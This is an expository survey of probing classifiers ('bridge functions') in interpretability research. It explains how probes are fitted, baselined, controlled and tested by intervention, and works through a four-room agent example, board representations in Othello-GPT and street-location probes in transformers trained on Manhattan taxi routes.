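# Bridge functions: mapping neural network activations onto human-defined categories of internal state

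## What a bridge function is and how one is built and tested

A bridge function takes the numbers that a neural network has computed at some point in its run and returns a category that a person defined beforehand, such as "the robot is in the kitchen", "the corner square holds a black disc" or "the statement is true". Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives a reason for wanting such functions: people explain one another's behaviour by beliefs and goals, and they will probably need the same vocabulary for AI systems.

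"Bridge function" is not a settled term. Most of the literature uses "probe", "probing classifier" or "diagnostic classifier", and other names include "decoder", "abstraction map", "alignment map" and "reporter". A probe is the most common kind of bridge function, which an investigator fits by supervised learning on examples labeled with the correct answer.

### Activations, labels and the function between them

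A simple example is an agent in a building with four rooms. The kitchen, hall, office and store are joined in a ring by doors, in that order clockwise. The agent's task is to reach the store. At each step, a network reads a short text about what the agent can see and outputs one of three moves (clockwise, anticlockwise or stay). The network processes the text in layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of d numbers, called an activation and written h, for each token (a word or a piece of one). *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, in which d is 2,880.

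The investigator's categories form a set C, here the four rooms. A bridge function g maps R^d, the space of all possible activations, to C or, more often, to probabilities over C. For example, one activation might yield 0.7 for the kitchen and 0.3 for the hall. The label set consists of C and the rule that assigns one category to each training example.

A bridge function can satisfy this definition even if the network itself does not use the room categories. A network that always leaves the hall clockwise can solve the task with three distinctions: go clockwise (hall or office), go anticlockwise (kitchen), stay (store). It does not need to distinguish the hall from the office. But g can only output categories in C, and if the activations still carry a trace of the wall colour in the text, g may separate hall from office very well. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, lists this among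 the method's built-in limits: the investigator must choose the property in advance, and the choice can bias the conclusion. A bridge function is faithful when its categories match distinctions that the network itself makes and uses. A good score that comes instead from the labels, the data or the fitted function is a label artefact.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, put the definition into a form that makes the danger easy to see. A state of the world w produces an observation α(w); the first part of the network, f₁, turns the observation into an activation; g turns the activation into a category. A separate function φ goes from the world to the category directly, as a person with a floor plan would. The network contains a model of the rooms if the two routes agree:

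g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

This condition alone is almost trivial to satisfy. Any g would satisfy it for some φ, and a complicated enough g can compute the room from an activation that merely preserves the input. Li and colleagues therefore require both g and φ to come from a class of simple functions fixed in advance. They also count the model as "learned" only if no equally simple function recovers the category from the raw input, and as "emergent" only if none recovers it from the output. The requirement for emergence excludes cases such as a network trained to name the room, which would be expected to represent the room in its last layers.

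### Fitting a probe

The investigator starts by choosing a layer and a token position. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, information flows from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones, so the last token before the network outputs its move is a natural choice. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, took activations from layers 7, 15 and 23, at the last three tokens of the prompt and the last three tokens of the model's written reasoning. If an investigator tries a dozen such combinations and reports the best, its score will be partly due to luck unless it was chosen on data separate from the final test.

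Next, the investigator keeps the network's weights frozen, lets the agent wander around the building over many runs, and stores the activation at every step. The simulator tracks the agent's location, so it supplies the label.

The simplest classifier to fit is linear:

g(h) = softmax(Ah + b)

A is a matrix with one row of weights per room and b is a list of four constants, so Ah + b yields one score per room. The softmax function exponentiates the four scores and divides each by their sum, which turns them into probabilities. As *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) sets out, training adjusts A and b to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability that g gave to the labelled room. A two-layer probe inserts an intermediate step:

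g(h) = softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁h))

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and this non-linearity lets the probe combine features in ways that no single weighted sum can. The extra layer also adds many adjustable numbers. With four rooms and d = 2,880, the linear probe has 11,524 of them, while a two-layer probe with 1,000 intermediate units has nearly 2.9 million.

There are two reasons to try a linear probe first. One is that networks seem to encode at least some concepts as directions in activation space, which a linear probe can read. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this the weak linear representation hypothesis and distinguishes it from the strong one, on which networks encode all concepts that way. The success of linear probes supports the weak hypothesis, but the strong one is false for some models. The other reason is that a weak probe is less able to compute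 the category itself rather than read it from the activation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues instead for the best-performing probe available, because a weaker one underestimates how much information the activation holds. Both positions are reasonable, since the strongest probe better estimates all the information in the activation and a linear probe better estimates the part that is ready for use.

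The last step is to test the probe on data kept out of training. How the data is split matters because consecutive steps of one run are near-duplicates. If a random split puts step 41 in training and step 42 in the test, the probe can score well just by matching one to the other. Okcu and colleagues instead split by state, using 80 per cent of the states for training and 20 per cent for testing, with no state in both. In the four-room building, the same method would hold out particular spots and viewing directions within each room, so that the probe has to classify views of the kitchen that were not in its training data.

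### Presence, use and belief

The modest interpretation of a high score on that test is that the activations contain information about the room. This is easy to achieve, because the room could usually be recovered from the input text and the network only has to preserve that information.

A stronger reading is that the network uses the information. In the simplest counterexample, given by Li and colleagues, the category is readable from one part of an activation, but all later computation uses the other part. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the same point by distinguishing information from exploitability. It adds that a probe's failure is poor evidence that the information is absent, since the network may hold it in a form the probe cannot read. Experimental results are mixed. Belinkov reports that Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for singular and plural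 to adjust a language model's activations, and that this improved the model's performance on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties such as part of speech from the activations and found that removing a property with a high probe score did not reliably cause a large loss of performance.

The strongest reading is that the network believes the agent is in that room. Belief is an attitude to a proposition, and Chalmers stresses that a system may hold different attitudes to the same proposition. "Office" may be readable from an activation because the agent is in the office, because the office is the next room on its route, or because the text has just mentioned it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which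 can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The representation should be accurate where the model has every reason to be right. It should be coherent, so that "in the kitchen" and "not in the kitchen" do not both come out as likely. The same decoding method should work across different subjects, and the model should use the representation in producing its output.

The usual way of labelling does not fit the belief reading. The simulator records the room the agent is in, but there is no record of the room the network represents it as being in, which is why a probe is needed. If the network's internal estimate of the room is wrong on one step in ten, a probe that reads this estimate perfectly will score 0.90 against the simulator's labels. A probe that ignores the estimate and infers the true room from wall colours, with a 10 per cent error rate, will get the same score. Training on true-room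 labels also pushes the fit towards the wall colours whenever they predict the label better than the estimate does, so a probe's score can rise even as it measures belief less accurately.

An investigator can tell whether a probe reads the truth or the network's estimate only on steps where the two differ. The investigator has to create such steps, for instance by moving the agent through a door in the dark or by feeding the network a false description. The agent's behaviour then gives independent evidence. Suppose the agent is in the office, the probe returns "kitchen", and the agent sets off anticlockwise, which is the right move from the kitchen but the wrong one from the office. The probe has then picked up something that the truth alone does not explain. Arghal and colleagues trained their probes on the true layout of a grid and call the decoded map the model's belief. They also compared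 the agent's moves with both the decoded map and the real one, and it is this comparison, not the training, that bears on whether the map is a belief.

### Floor and ceiling

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, starts from the observation that a raw probe score has no fixed meaning, and places it between two reference points. The floor is the score that a good predictor reaches from a declared set of simple inputs, without the activations. The ceiling is the score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that the probe recovers is

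U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose the room probe scores 0.90. The investigator declares two simple inputs, the wall colour in the current view and the last move. A classifier trained on those alone names the right room 85 per cent of the time, so the floor is 0.85. The full text always determines the room, so the ceiling is 1.00. U = (0.90 − 0.85) / (1.00 − 0.85) = 0.05 / 0.15, or one third, which means the probe achieves a third of the possible improvement over wall colour and last move alone. If the declared inputs had done no better than guessing among four rooms, the floor would have been 0.25 and the same score would have given U = 0.87. If the floor exceeds the score, U is negative.

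Errors in the floor or ceiling carry over into U, and a narrow headroom magnifies them. Underestimating either one makes U too high. If a better classifier on the same simple inputs would have reached 0.88, the true U in the example is 0.02 / 0.12, about one sixth. With 400 test steps, the sampling error of the score alone is about 0.015, a tenth of the headroom. Choosing the simple inputs also takes judgement, so Garg recommends declaring them before looking at any probe score, or reporting several nested sets where no single choice is obvious.

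Headroom can disappear in two ways. If every room has its own wall colour, the simple inputs are enough to answer the question, and the floor rises to the ceiling. If the lights are off, even the full input reveals little, and the ceiling falls to the floor. Garg demonstrated the second effect on small transformers that learned to pool the results of several studies, a task where the floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. The probe's target was the total precision of the studies, and its score was R², the share of the target's variance that it explains. When the test data changed to noisier studies, the score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and U rose from 0.78 to 0.82. The score fell because the data had become less informative, while the network was still extracting as large a share of the available information as before.

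*Conditional probing* (2021) already measured how much an activation adds to a baseline. Garg adds a ceiling, without which we can't tell whether a gain of 0.05 is a third of the possible improvement or nearly all of it. For published probes of Othello boards and of true and false statements, such baselines account almost entirely for some well-known scores, while other scores hold up.

### Random labels and untrained networks

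A floor shows how much the input gives away. It leaves open how much the probe contributes by memorising. For that, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a control: fit the same kind of probe, by the same procedure, to labels that mean nothing. Their real task was to read the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, a language model of the time. For the control they gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and kept it fixed, so that a word carried the same arbitrary tag wherever it occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. The difference between the two accuracies is the selectivity:

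selectivity = score on real labels − score on random labels

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Two-layer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two-layer, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate on the real task, grammar. The large two-layer probe does nearly as well on the nonsense task, so its grammar score of 97.3 is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units lowers its grammar accuracy by a tenth of a point and removes much of its capacity to memorise.

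The control depends on repetition. A fresh random label for every single example would leave nothing to learn, and any probe would score at chance on new data. To carry the idea over to the building, one would give each distinct view a random room and keep it, and let the same views occur in training and test. Under a strict split by state, the random-label score drops to chance automatically, because the split has already blocked memorisation. The investigator then has to ask what else the probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to fit the control to the suspicion. Its probes predict whether patching a given hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed, and early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by reading position alone. One control gives every state at a position the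 same random label; another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. Against the shuffled labels all 50 probes at the layers of main interest kept a positive margin, on average 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. (These are differences in AUROC, a measure of ranking on which guessing scores 0.5.)

High selectivity is evidence about a probe's capacity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, goes too far in reading it as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. A room probe that reads only wall colour could be highly selective, because wall colour predicts the real labels but not the random ones, so high selectivity leaves the question of the floor open. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* also objects that the control is an odd comparison, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in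 the real task but has only one label in the control, where pure memorisation is therefore the best strategy.

A different control keeps the labels and replaces the network. The investigator builds the same architecture with random weights, fits the same probe to its activations and looks at

score on the trained network − score on the untrained network

Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's context-free word vectors through an untrained network instead of the trained layers. A linear probe reached 96.3 per cent accuracy on the output, compared with 96.6 on ELMo's second layer and 97.2 on its first, so almost all of the accuracy was available without any training on context. The selectivities differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer. The probe on the untrained network therefore seems to have relied more on the identity of the word to reach nearly the same accuracy,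 which neither control would have revealed alone.

### Intervention

None of these comparisons touches the network while it runs, so none can establish use. An intervention does. The investigator stops the computation at the chosen layer, changes h to h′ so that the bridge function returns a different category, lets the rest of the network finish, and checks whether the behaviour changes as the new category predicts. Write f₂ for the rest of the network and π(c) for the move that fits category c. The success rate is the share of runs in which

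move(f₂(h′)) = π(g(h′))

With a linear probe there is an obvious way to make the edit. Each room has its row of weights in A, and

h′ = h + α(w_office − w_kitchen)

raises the office's score relative to the kitchen's by α times the squared length of the difference between the rows. A large enough α turns "kitchen" into "office". The agent should then head for the store clockwise, where before it would have gone anticlockwise. An edit from hall to office would test nothing in a network that leaves both rooms clockwise. Another form of edit swaps in all or part of an activation from a run in which the agent really was in the office, and a refinement called distributed alignment search learns the coordinates in which to make the swap.

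The prediction does not have to cover everything the network outputs. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single unit that Radford and colleagues (2017) found in a network trained to continue product reviews. The unit's value tracked the reviewer's mood. Holding the value at zero made the continuations negative and holding it at one made them positive, though the value never determined which letter came next.

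A failed intervention is hard to interpret because the layers of a transformer share a common channel, and later layers can read the original information from places the edit did not reach. A successful intervention should be compared with an equally long edit in a random direction, to rule out that any disturbance of that size sends the agent clockwise. Even then, the result shows only that the edited direction influences the move, not that the network draws the line between rooms where the investigator drew it. If the method of choosing what to swap is flexible enough, even untrained networks can pass the test.

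### The transition test

Rooms follow one another by rules. An agent in the kitchen that goes clockwise is next in the hall, unless it finds the door locked. If the decoded categories are the network's running estimate of its position, they should obey the same rules. Let T be the function that gives the next room from the current one, the action a and the new observation o. The test is whether

g(h(t+1)) = T(g(h(t)), a(t), o(t+1))

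holds from step to step. When g returns probabilities, T becomes a rule for updating them: shift the probabilities as the action requires, multiply each by the likelihood of the new observation in that room, and rescale so that they sum to one.

This is the least developed of the checks. Li and colleagues restrict their definition to states and leave the effects of actions to future work. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss whether a model's beliefs should be consistent over time, with updating by the rules of probability as the standard example, but do not require it. The information needed for this check is easy to get in artificial worlds, though. In the grid that Okcu and colleagues use, T is exact. A valid move shifts the agent by one cell, and a move into a wall or a locked door leaves it in place.

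A probe can pass this test even if the network doesn't track anything. The real building follows T, so a probe that reads the true room off the current input at every step will follow T too. If the agent mostly stays put, even a function that always answers "kitchen" will pass on most steps. The informative steps are those that follow a mistake. Suppose the agent is in the kitchen, the probe returns "office", and the agent goes clockwise through a dark doorway where it can see nothing. If the network is carrying an estimate forward, the error should persist and the next decoded room should be the store. If the probe is instead reading cues afresh with independent errors, is right nine times in ten and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other three rooms, it will return "store" about once in thirty times.

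## Board squares in a model trained on Othello moves

Othello is convenient for studying bridge functions because a short program can compute the correct label for every square after every move. The network's input is only a list of the squares where the players placed their discs, so if a probe finds a board in the activations, either the network or the probe computed it. Researchers have tried two label sets on the same network, "black, white or empty" and "mine, theirs or empty", and reached opposite conclusions about whether a linear probe can read the board.

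### The game and the first probes

Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A legal move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between the new disc and another of the mover's discs. The trapped discs flip to the mover's colour. For example, Black can open on C5, which traps the white disc on D5 between C5 and the black disc on E5 and turns it black. If White answers on C6, the disc on D5 lies diagonally between the white discs on C6 and E4, and it turns white again. Because discs can flip, knowing who played on a square isn't enough to determine its present colour, so a network that tracks the board has to track the flips too.

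In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, to continue lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty, and each activation vector has 512 numbers. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 140,000 championship games. The top prediction of the version trained on random games was illegal in 0.01 per cent of positions, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this low error rate, because it was still only 0.02 per cent when the training data left out every game that opened on C5, a quarter of all possible games.

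They then fitted 64 probes, one per square, to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer, in per cent.

| Network | Linear probes | Two-layer probes |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

Two-layer probes could not compute the board from an untrained network's activations, so their success on the trained network reflects what it learned in training. Linear probes did only six points better on the trained network than on the untrained one. Li and colleagues (2022) concluded that the network's representation of the board is "nonlinear in an essential way". That conclusion is now mostly of historical interest, because it depended on using "black" and "white" as labels.

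### Colour as a product

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "theirs" otherwise, so a black disc was "mine" on Black's turns and "theirs" on White's. A linear probe reached 99.6 per cent accuracy with these relative labels, compared with at most 75.0 per cent at any layer with colour labels. This was also slightly higher than the 98.7 per cent that a two-layer probe reached with colour labels.

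To see why, suppose a square holds a disc and the activation contains just two numbers: r, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and p, which is +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour c, which is +1 for black and −1 for white, is then the product of r and p.

| Player to move (p) | Owner of the disc (r) | Colour (c = r × p) |
|---|---|---|
| Black (+1) | mine (+1) | black (+1) |
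| Black (+1) | theirs (−1) | white (−1) |
| White (−1) | mine (+1) | white (−1) |
| White (−1) | theirs (−1) | black (+1) |

A linear readout computes a score ar + bp + k and outputs "black" when the score is positive. The two black rows require a + b + k > 0 and −a − b + k > 0, which add up to k > 0. The two white rows require −a + b + k < 0 and a − b + k < 0, which add up to k < 0. No choice of weights satisfies all four conditions. If all four cases are equally common, training with cross-entropy loss ends at a = b = k = 0, and the readout assigns probability one half to both black and white for every input.

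A two-layer probe has no such trouble, because

c = ReLU(r + p) + ReLU(−r − p) − 1

holds in all four rows. Two intermediate units are enough. In this toy case the probe does the multiplication itself, so its high score on colour doesn't mean that the network computed colour.

The 75 per cent plateau is about what this account predicts. A linear probe can easily detect whether a square is empty, since filled squares stay filled. Nanda and colleagues found that such a probe separated empty from occupied squares with 98.9 per cent accuracy after the first layer's attention step alone. On average over a game, about 46 per cent of squares are empty. A probe that got all of those right and guessed the colour of every disc at random would score 0.46 + 0.54/2 = 0.73.

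The two label sets carry the same information once the turn is known. On odd turns they coincide, so a linear probe restricted to those turns would read colour and ownership equally well. The colour probes scored poorly because they had no single set of weights that works on both odd and even turns. The labels caused this poor score, whereas in a label artefact they cause a good one. Relabelling is therefore a quick test to run before concluding that a network lacks a category or stores it non-linearly, although someone has to think of the right labels.

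Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) point out in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* that the rule for a legal move refers only to the mover's discs and the opponent's. One rule therefore serves both players when discs are labelled this way. With colour labels, the network would have to combine each disc's colour with whose turn it is before it could apply the rule.

The untrained-network baseline in the 2023 comparison should be given little weight. The linear probe that Nanda and colleagues fitted to that network scored between 34 and 37 per cent, which is less than it would have scored by always predicting "empty". The corresponding figure from the 2022 study, about 73 per cent, is a more credible estimate of how accurately a linear probe can predict the board squares from an untrained network.

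### Editing the board

To find out whether the network uses the board when it chooses moves, Li and colleagues (2022) intervened on one square at a time. They used gradient descent, the procedure that normally adjusts a network's weights, to change the activation x until the probe returned a different label:

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x

Here α is the step size and L is the cross-entropy between the probe's output and the board with the altered square. For an altered board with N legal moves, they took the network's N highest-ranked moves and added the number of illegal moves included to the number of legal moves left out. Each illegal move in the list displaces a legal one, so each mistake counts twice.

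Over 1,000 cases, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors against the altered board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Another 1,000 cases used boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, so the network can't have learned the right moves for them from any game. The edit still reduced the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06. A general disturbance of the activations is also unlikely to explain these results, because the error count is low only when the network's predicted moves almost exactly match the legal moves on the altered board.

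The edits had to cover several layers because each one changed only the activation at the position of the latest move, while later layers also take in activations from earlier moves, which still carry the original board. Editing layer 4 and every layer after it worked best. In one example, a flipped disc on C4 reverted to its old colour one layer after the edit, but it stayed flipped when the edit was repeated at later layers.

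With relative labels, a linear probe is enough, and editing a square means adding a multiple of the probe's weights for the desired label at that square to the activations at each layer. For flipped discs, Nanda and colleagues measured 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without an edit. For discs erased by adding the "empty" direction, they measured 0.02, compared with 2.73. The same "mine" vector works on Black's turns and on White's, whereas a "black" vector built from it would have to change sign at every move. The success of these edits is stronger evidence for the relative category than the probe's accuracy, because it depends on how the later layers respond to the direction. However, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), who steered all eight layers in the same way in *MetaOthello*, caution that this may intervene more than necessary.

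### What the placement of discs gives away

Much of the 99.6 per cent accuracy could come from information that is easy to read from the move list. Garg measured how much by training predictors on three nested summaries of the moves, none of which takes flips into account. The smallest contains only the move number and the position of the square. The next adds whether the square was among the last four moves, which player moved there, and how far it is from the latest move. The largest adds whether either player has ever played on the square, which one, and how long ago, which is equivalent to the board as it would look if discs never flipped. The highest possible score is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board.

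| Source of the prediction | Colour labels | Relative labels |
|---|---|---|
| Move number and position | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| With recent moves added | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| With all disc placements added | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| Non-linear probe on activations | 0.89 | 0.985 |

The floors are nearly the same for both label sets, so relative labels are not easier to predict in themselves. The rise from 0.745 to 0.986 comes from how the network represents the board.

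The linear colour probe falls below the placement floor, again because of the product. The placement predictor gets the colour right on 64 per cent of occupied squares. Assuming the linear colour probe makes no mistakes on empty squares, it is right on only about 53 per cent of occupied ones, so it detects little beyond whether a square is occupied. On the scale from floor to ceiling it scores −0.30. Part of that deficit arises because the floor comes from boosted decision trees, which, unlike a linear probe, can represent products. With a linear predictor, the floor drops to 0.762 and the probe's score rises to −0.07. The conclusion still holds, because adding the activations to the placement summary changes its accuracy by −0.001.

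The relative probe recovers 92 per cent of the distance from the placement floor to the ceiling. The flips account for all of that distance, so the result is good evidence that the network tracks them. In the all-linear comparison, adding the activations to the placement summary raises accuracy by 0.18. The non-linear colour probe recovers 45 per cent, but this is a low estimate, since Garg trained on only about 4,700 positions per square and the 2022 probes did much better. Garg also notes that a summary containing a rough guess at the flips would raise the floor, so the 92 per cent could fall if the probe were compared with a better summary than placement alone.

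Hazineh and colleagues found that a linear probe with relative labels succeeds even on a single-layer network. This is less surprising given that a probe can score roughly 81 per cent from placements alone, without accounting for any flips. In the full model, their probe already scores 90.8 per cent at the first layer.

### Other networks, other rules and illegal moves

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the same games, including T5, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. When trained on all the random games, each made illegal moves less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent. Yuan and Søgaard distrust probes because a probe can exploit spurious correlations, so they fitted a linear map from one network's activations to another's and found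 that the mapped activations were highly similar. This method uses no human labels, so it avoids label artefacts. But it can't identify what the networks have in common, and all of them would share a record of who played where.

Chawla and colleagues trained networks on variants of Othello with different rules, so the same list of moves can lead to different boards. In one variant, a move flips only the outermost two of the trapped discs. In another, trapped discs leave the board, and a move is legal if it is next to one of the mover's own discs. Linear probes with relative labels recovered the board in every variant, so the relative format evidently does not depend on the details of flipping. When they trained networks on two games at once, editing the board representation for one game worked almost as well with probe weights from the other game as with that game's own weights.

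To study how the network gets from the board to a move, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to predict the activity of individual neurons with small decision trees. The trees' inputs were the state of each square in relative terms, the latest move and the discs that had just flipped. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, a tree only four levels deep explained more than 70 per cent of the variance. Some of these neurons respond when a move becomes legal along a particular diagonal.

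Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons for one such pattern at a time. Outside the middle of the board, the probability of the legal move fell below a hundredth of its original value in 7.7 per cent of the cases where that pattern made the move legal, and in 0.76 per cent of the cases where a different pattern did. The tenfold difference is good evidence that the trees describe what the neurons do. But 7.7 per cent is low, which suggests that the network usually has other ways of arriving at the same move.

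Illegal moves give a board probe no correct label, because the rules don't define the next board. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, divided these moves into those onto an occupied square, those that trap no discs, and those that would have been legal for the other player. Linear probes on layer 5 distinguished legal from illegal moves, and the three kinds of illegal move from one another.

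They also built a detector that needs no labels. It measures the distance between the activations at consecutive moves, which tends to be smaller after an illegal move than is normal for that stage of a game. The detector ranks an illegal move above a legal one 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Applying it to the output of a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, raises this to 75 per cent. It works best on moves that trap nothing (76 per cent on the raw activations), possibly because these moves flip no discs and so leave less of the board to update. Because the detector uses only the size of the change in the activations, it does not show whether the illegal disc appears on the decoded board or whether discs around it flip anyway.

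The training games also matter. Cao and colleagues cite a finding by Vafa and colleagues (2024) about the version of the network trained on championship games. It predicts a move after one opening but rejects the same move after another opening that leads to the same board. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones makes most of its games invalid. Cao and colleagues take this as a warning that a network can make almost no illegal moves, and probes can decode its board almost perfectly, even when it has memorised sequences. The 2022 measurements don't quite support this, because the championship version chose an illegal move 5.17 per cent of the time and the best probes misread 9.4 per cent of its squares, both far higher error rates than for the version trained on random games.

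### Whether "mine or theirs" is the network's own category

Some evidence for the relative category comes without a probe, from attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier positions. Nanda and colleagues found that some heads take information only from the mover's own past moves and others only from the opponent's, so each head switches between odd and even positions at every turn. Sorting discs by colour would not obviously require this alternation.

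The same study also found that the network represents which discs flipped on the latest move, information that is in neither label set. A linear probe can identify these discs with an F1 score of about 97 out of 100, a measure that accounts for both missed flips and false alarms. Subtracting the probe's direction for a flipped disc from the activations makes the network predict moves roughly as if the disc had never flipped, with an average of 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without the edit.

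From about the 30th move onwards, the correct set of legal moves often appears at an earlier layer than a fully correct board does, so not every move depends on a finished board. Most of the remaining empty squares may be legal late in the game, so simpler cues could be enough. Edits to the board still work in these positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network seems to use both the board and some shortcuts. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg regard such a mixture as a world model that explains only part of the network's behaviour.

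Relabelling the squares can't settle whether the model uses the labels "mine, theirs, empty" or a pair of scales, one for occupied against empty and one for mover against opponent. Each description is a linear recombination of the other, so a linear probe can't distinguish them. It can distinguish "black" from "mine" because converting one to the other requires multiplying a square's colour by whose turn it is, which isn't a linear operation.

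*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) describes a probe that learns one vector per square and one per label, and combines them. An ordinary set of linear probes has 192 separate directions, one for each of three labels on each of 64 squares. The combined probe reaches 99 per cent accuracy with 57.5 per cent as many parameters as the ordinary set. Its three label vectors differ mainly along two axes, empty against occupied and current player against opponent.

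The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explains 54 per cent of the variance in how similar their vectors are. When Lee and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to random codes for the same boards, the figure was 24 per cent, so the layout comes partly from the network and partly from the boards themselves. Edits through this probe brought the errors close to zero, though Lee and colleagues tried ten strengths for each edit on every test case, which makes a low error easier to reach. They decline to claim that the network itself stores the board in this form.

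The network distinguishes the mover's discs from the opponent's and uses the distinction to choose moves, so the relative probe, which labels discs "mine" or "theirs", is faithful by that standard. Calling "mine or theirs" the network's own category would mean that no other description fits better, and there is little evidence for that. The trees that Singh and colleagues fitted, for example, received the board only in relative terms, so their success isn't evidence that another description would have done worse.

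The variants of the game don't show whether the relative format comes from the rules or the network either, because all of them treat Black and White alike. A game in which only Black may play on the edge squares would make the legality of a move depend on colour. If a linear probe could then recover colour across both odd and even turns, the relative format in ordinary Othello would seem to come from the rules. If it still could not, the format would more likely come from how this kind of network processes alternating moves.

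## Street location in a model trained on Manhattan taxi routes

A probe can correctly read a taxi's location from a network's activations even if the network does not treat that location as a single place. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi directions. A linear probe identified the taxi's current junction more than 90% of the time, but the same transformers often allowed different turns from the same junction depending on the route taken to reach it.

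### When two routes lead to the same place

The criterion behind this finding is the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result from the late 1950s about formal languages. A formal language is a set of permitted sequences, for example all the routes that a street plan allows. Two histories s₁ and s₂ lead to the same state exactly when, for every continuation x,

s₁x is permitted ⇔ s₂x is permitted

If this rule sorts all histories into a finite number of groups, those groups are the states of the smallest machine that recognises the language. A place is then defined by the routes available from it, without names or coordinates.

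One example is a city block whose four corners are connected by two-way streets along the west, south and east sides, with no street along the north side.

| Junction | Possible next turns | Possible pairs of turns |
|---|---|---|
| A (north-west) | S | S-N, S-E |
| B (north-east) | S | S-N, S-W |
| C (south-west) | N, E | N-S, E-N, E-W |
| D (south-east) | N, W | N-S, W-N, W-E |

Suppose a taxi starts at A. The histories S-N-S and S-E-W both end at C, and the same continuations are possible after each, so they lead to the same state. The history S-E-N ends at B. A and B both allow only S as the next turn, so distinguishing them requires looking two turns ahead, where S-E is possible from A but not from B.

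Legal predictions are weak evidence that a model has a map of the streets. A model that tracked only whether the taxi was on the north or south side of the block could always predict S from the north and N from the south without ever predicting an illegal turn. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has the whole map if, after every history, it gives some probability to every legal turn and none to any illegal one, but a model that comes very close to that standard can still be far from having the map.

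### The routes and the location probe

The taxi records from 2014 give only the start and end of each ride, so Vafa and colleagues constructed the routes themselves, on a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence names the origin and destination, lists the turns as compass directions and finishes with an end marker. They trained separate transformers on three kinds of route:

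- Shortest paths are the shortest routes between pickup and drop-off (2.9 million sequences).
- Noisy shortest paths are the shortest routes after randomly lengthening the streets to imitate traffic (31 million).
- Random walks start anywhere and take a random legal turn at every junction (91 million).

Each model produced a legal route 96 to 99 per cent of the time when given an origin and destination that had not appeared together in training. The model trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

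The linear probe predicted the current junction from the last layer's activations with 91 to 99 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for an untrained transformer. In a regular street grid, the origin and a running count of turns in each direction nearly determine the junction. A probe could therefore score well by using that count, even if the network had no record of which streets exist. Vafa and colleagues did not measure how accurately such a count would predict the junction, so the appropriate baseline for this probe is unknown.

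### Compression and distinction

The compression test takes two histories of equal length that end at the same junction and have the same destination. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations from the model after one history and checked whether the model also gave every turn in them a probability above 1 per cent after the other. The model fails if any turn does not meet that threshold. On the city block, a model would fail if it gave E a probability of 30 per cent after S-N-S and 0.5 per cent after S-E-W.

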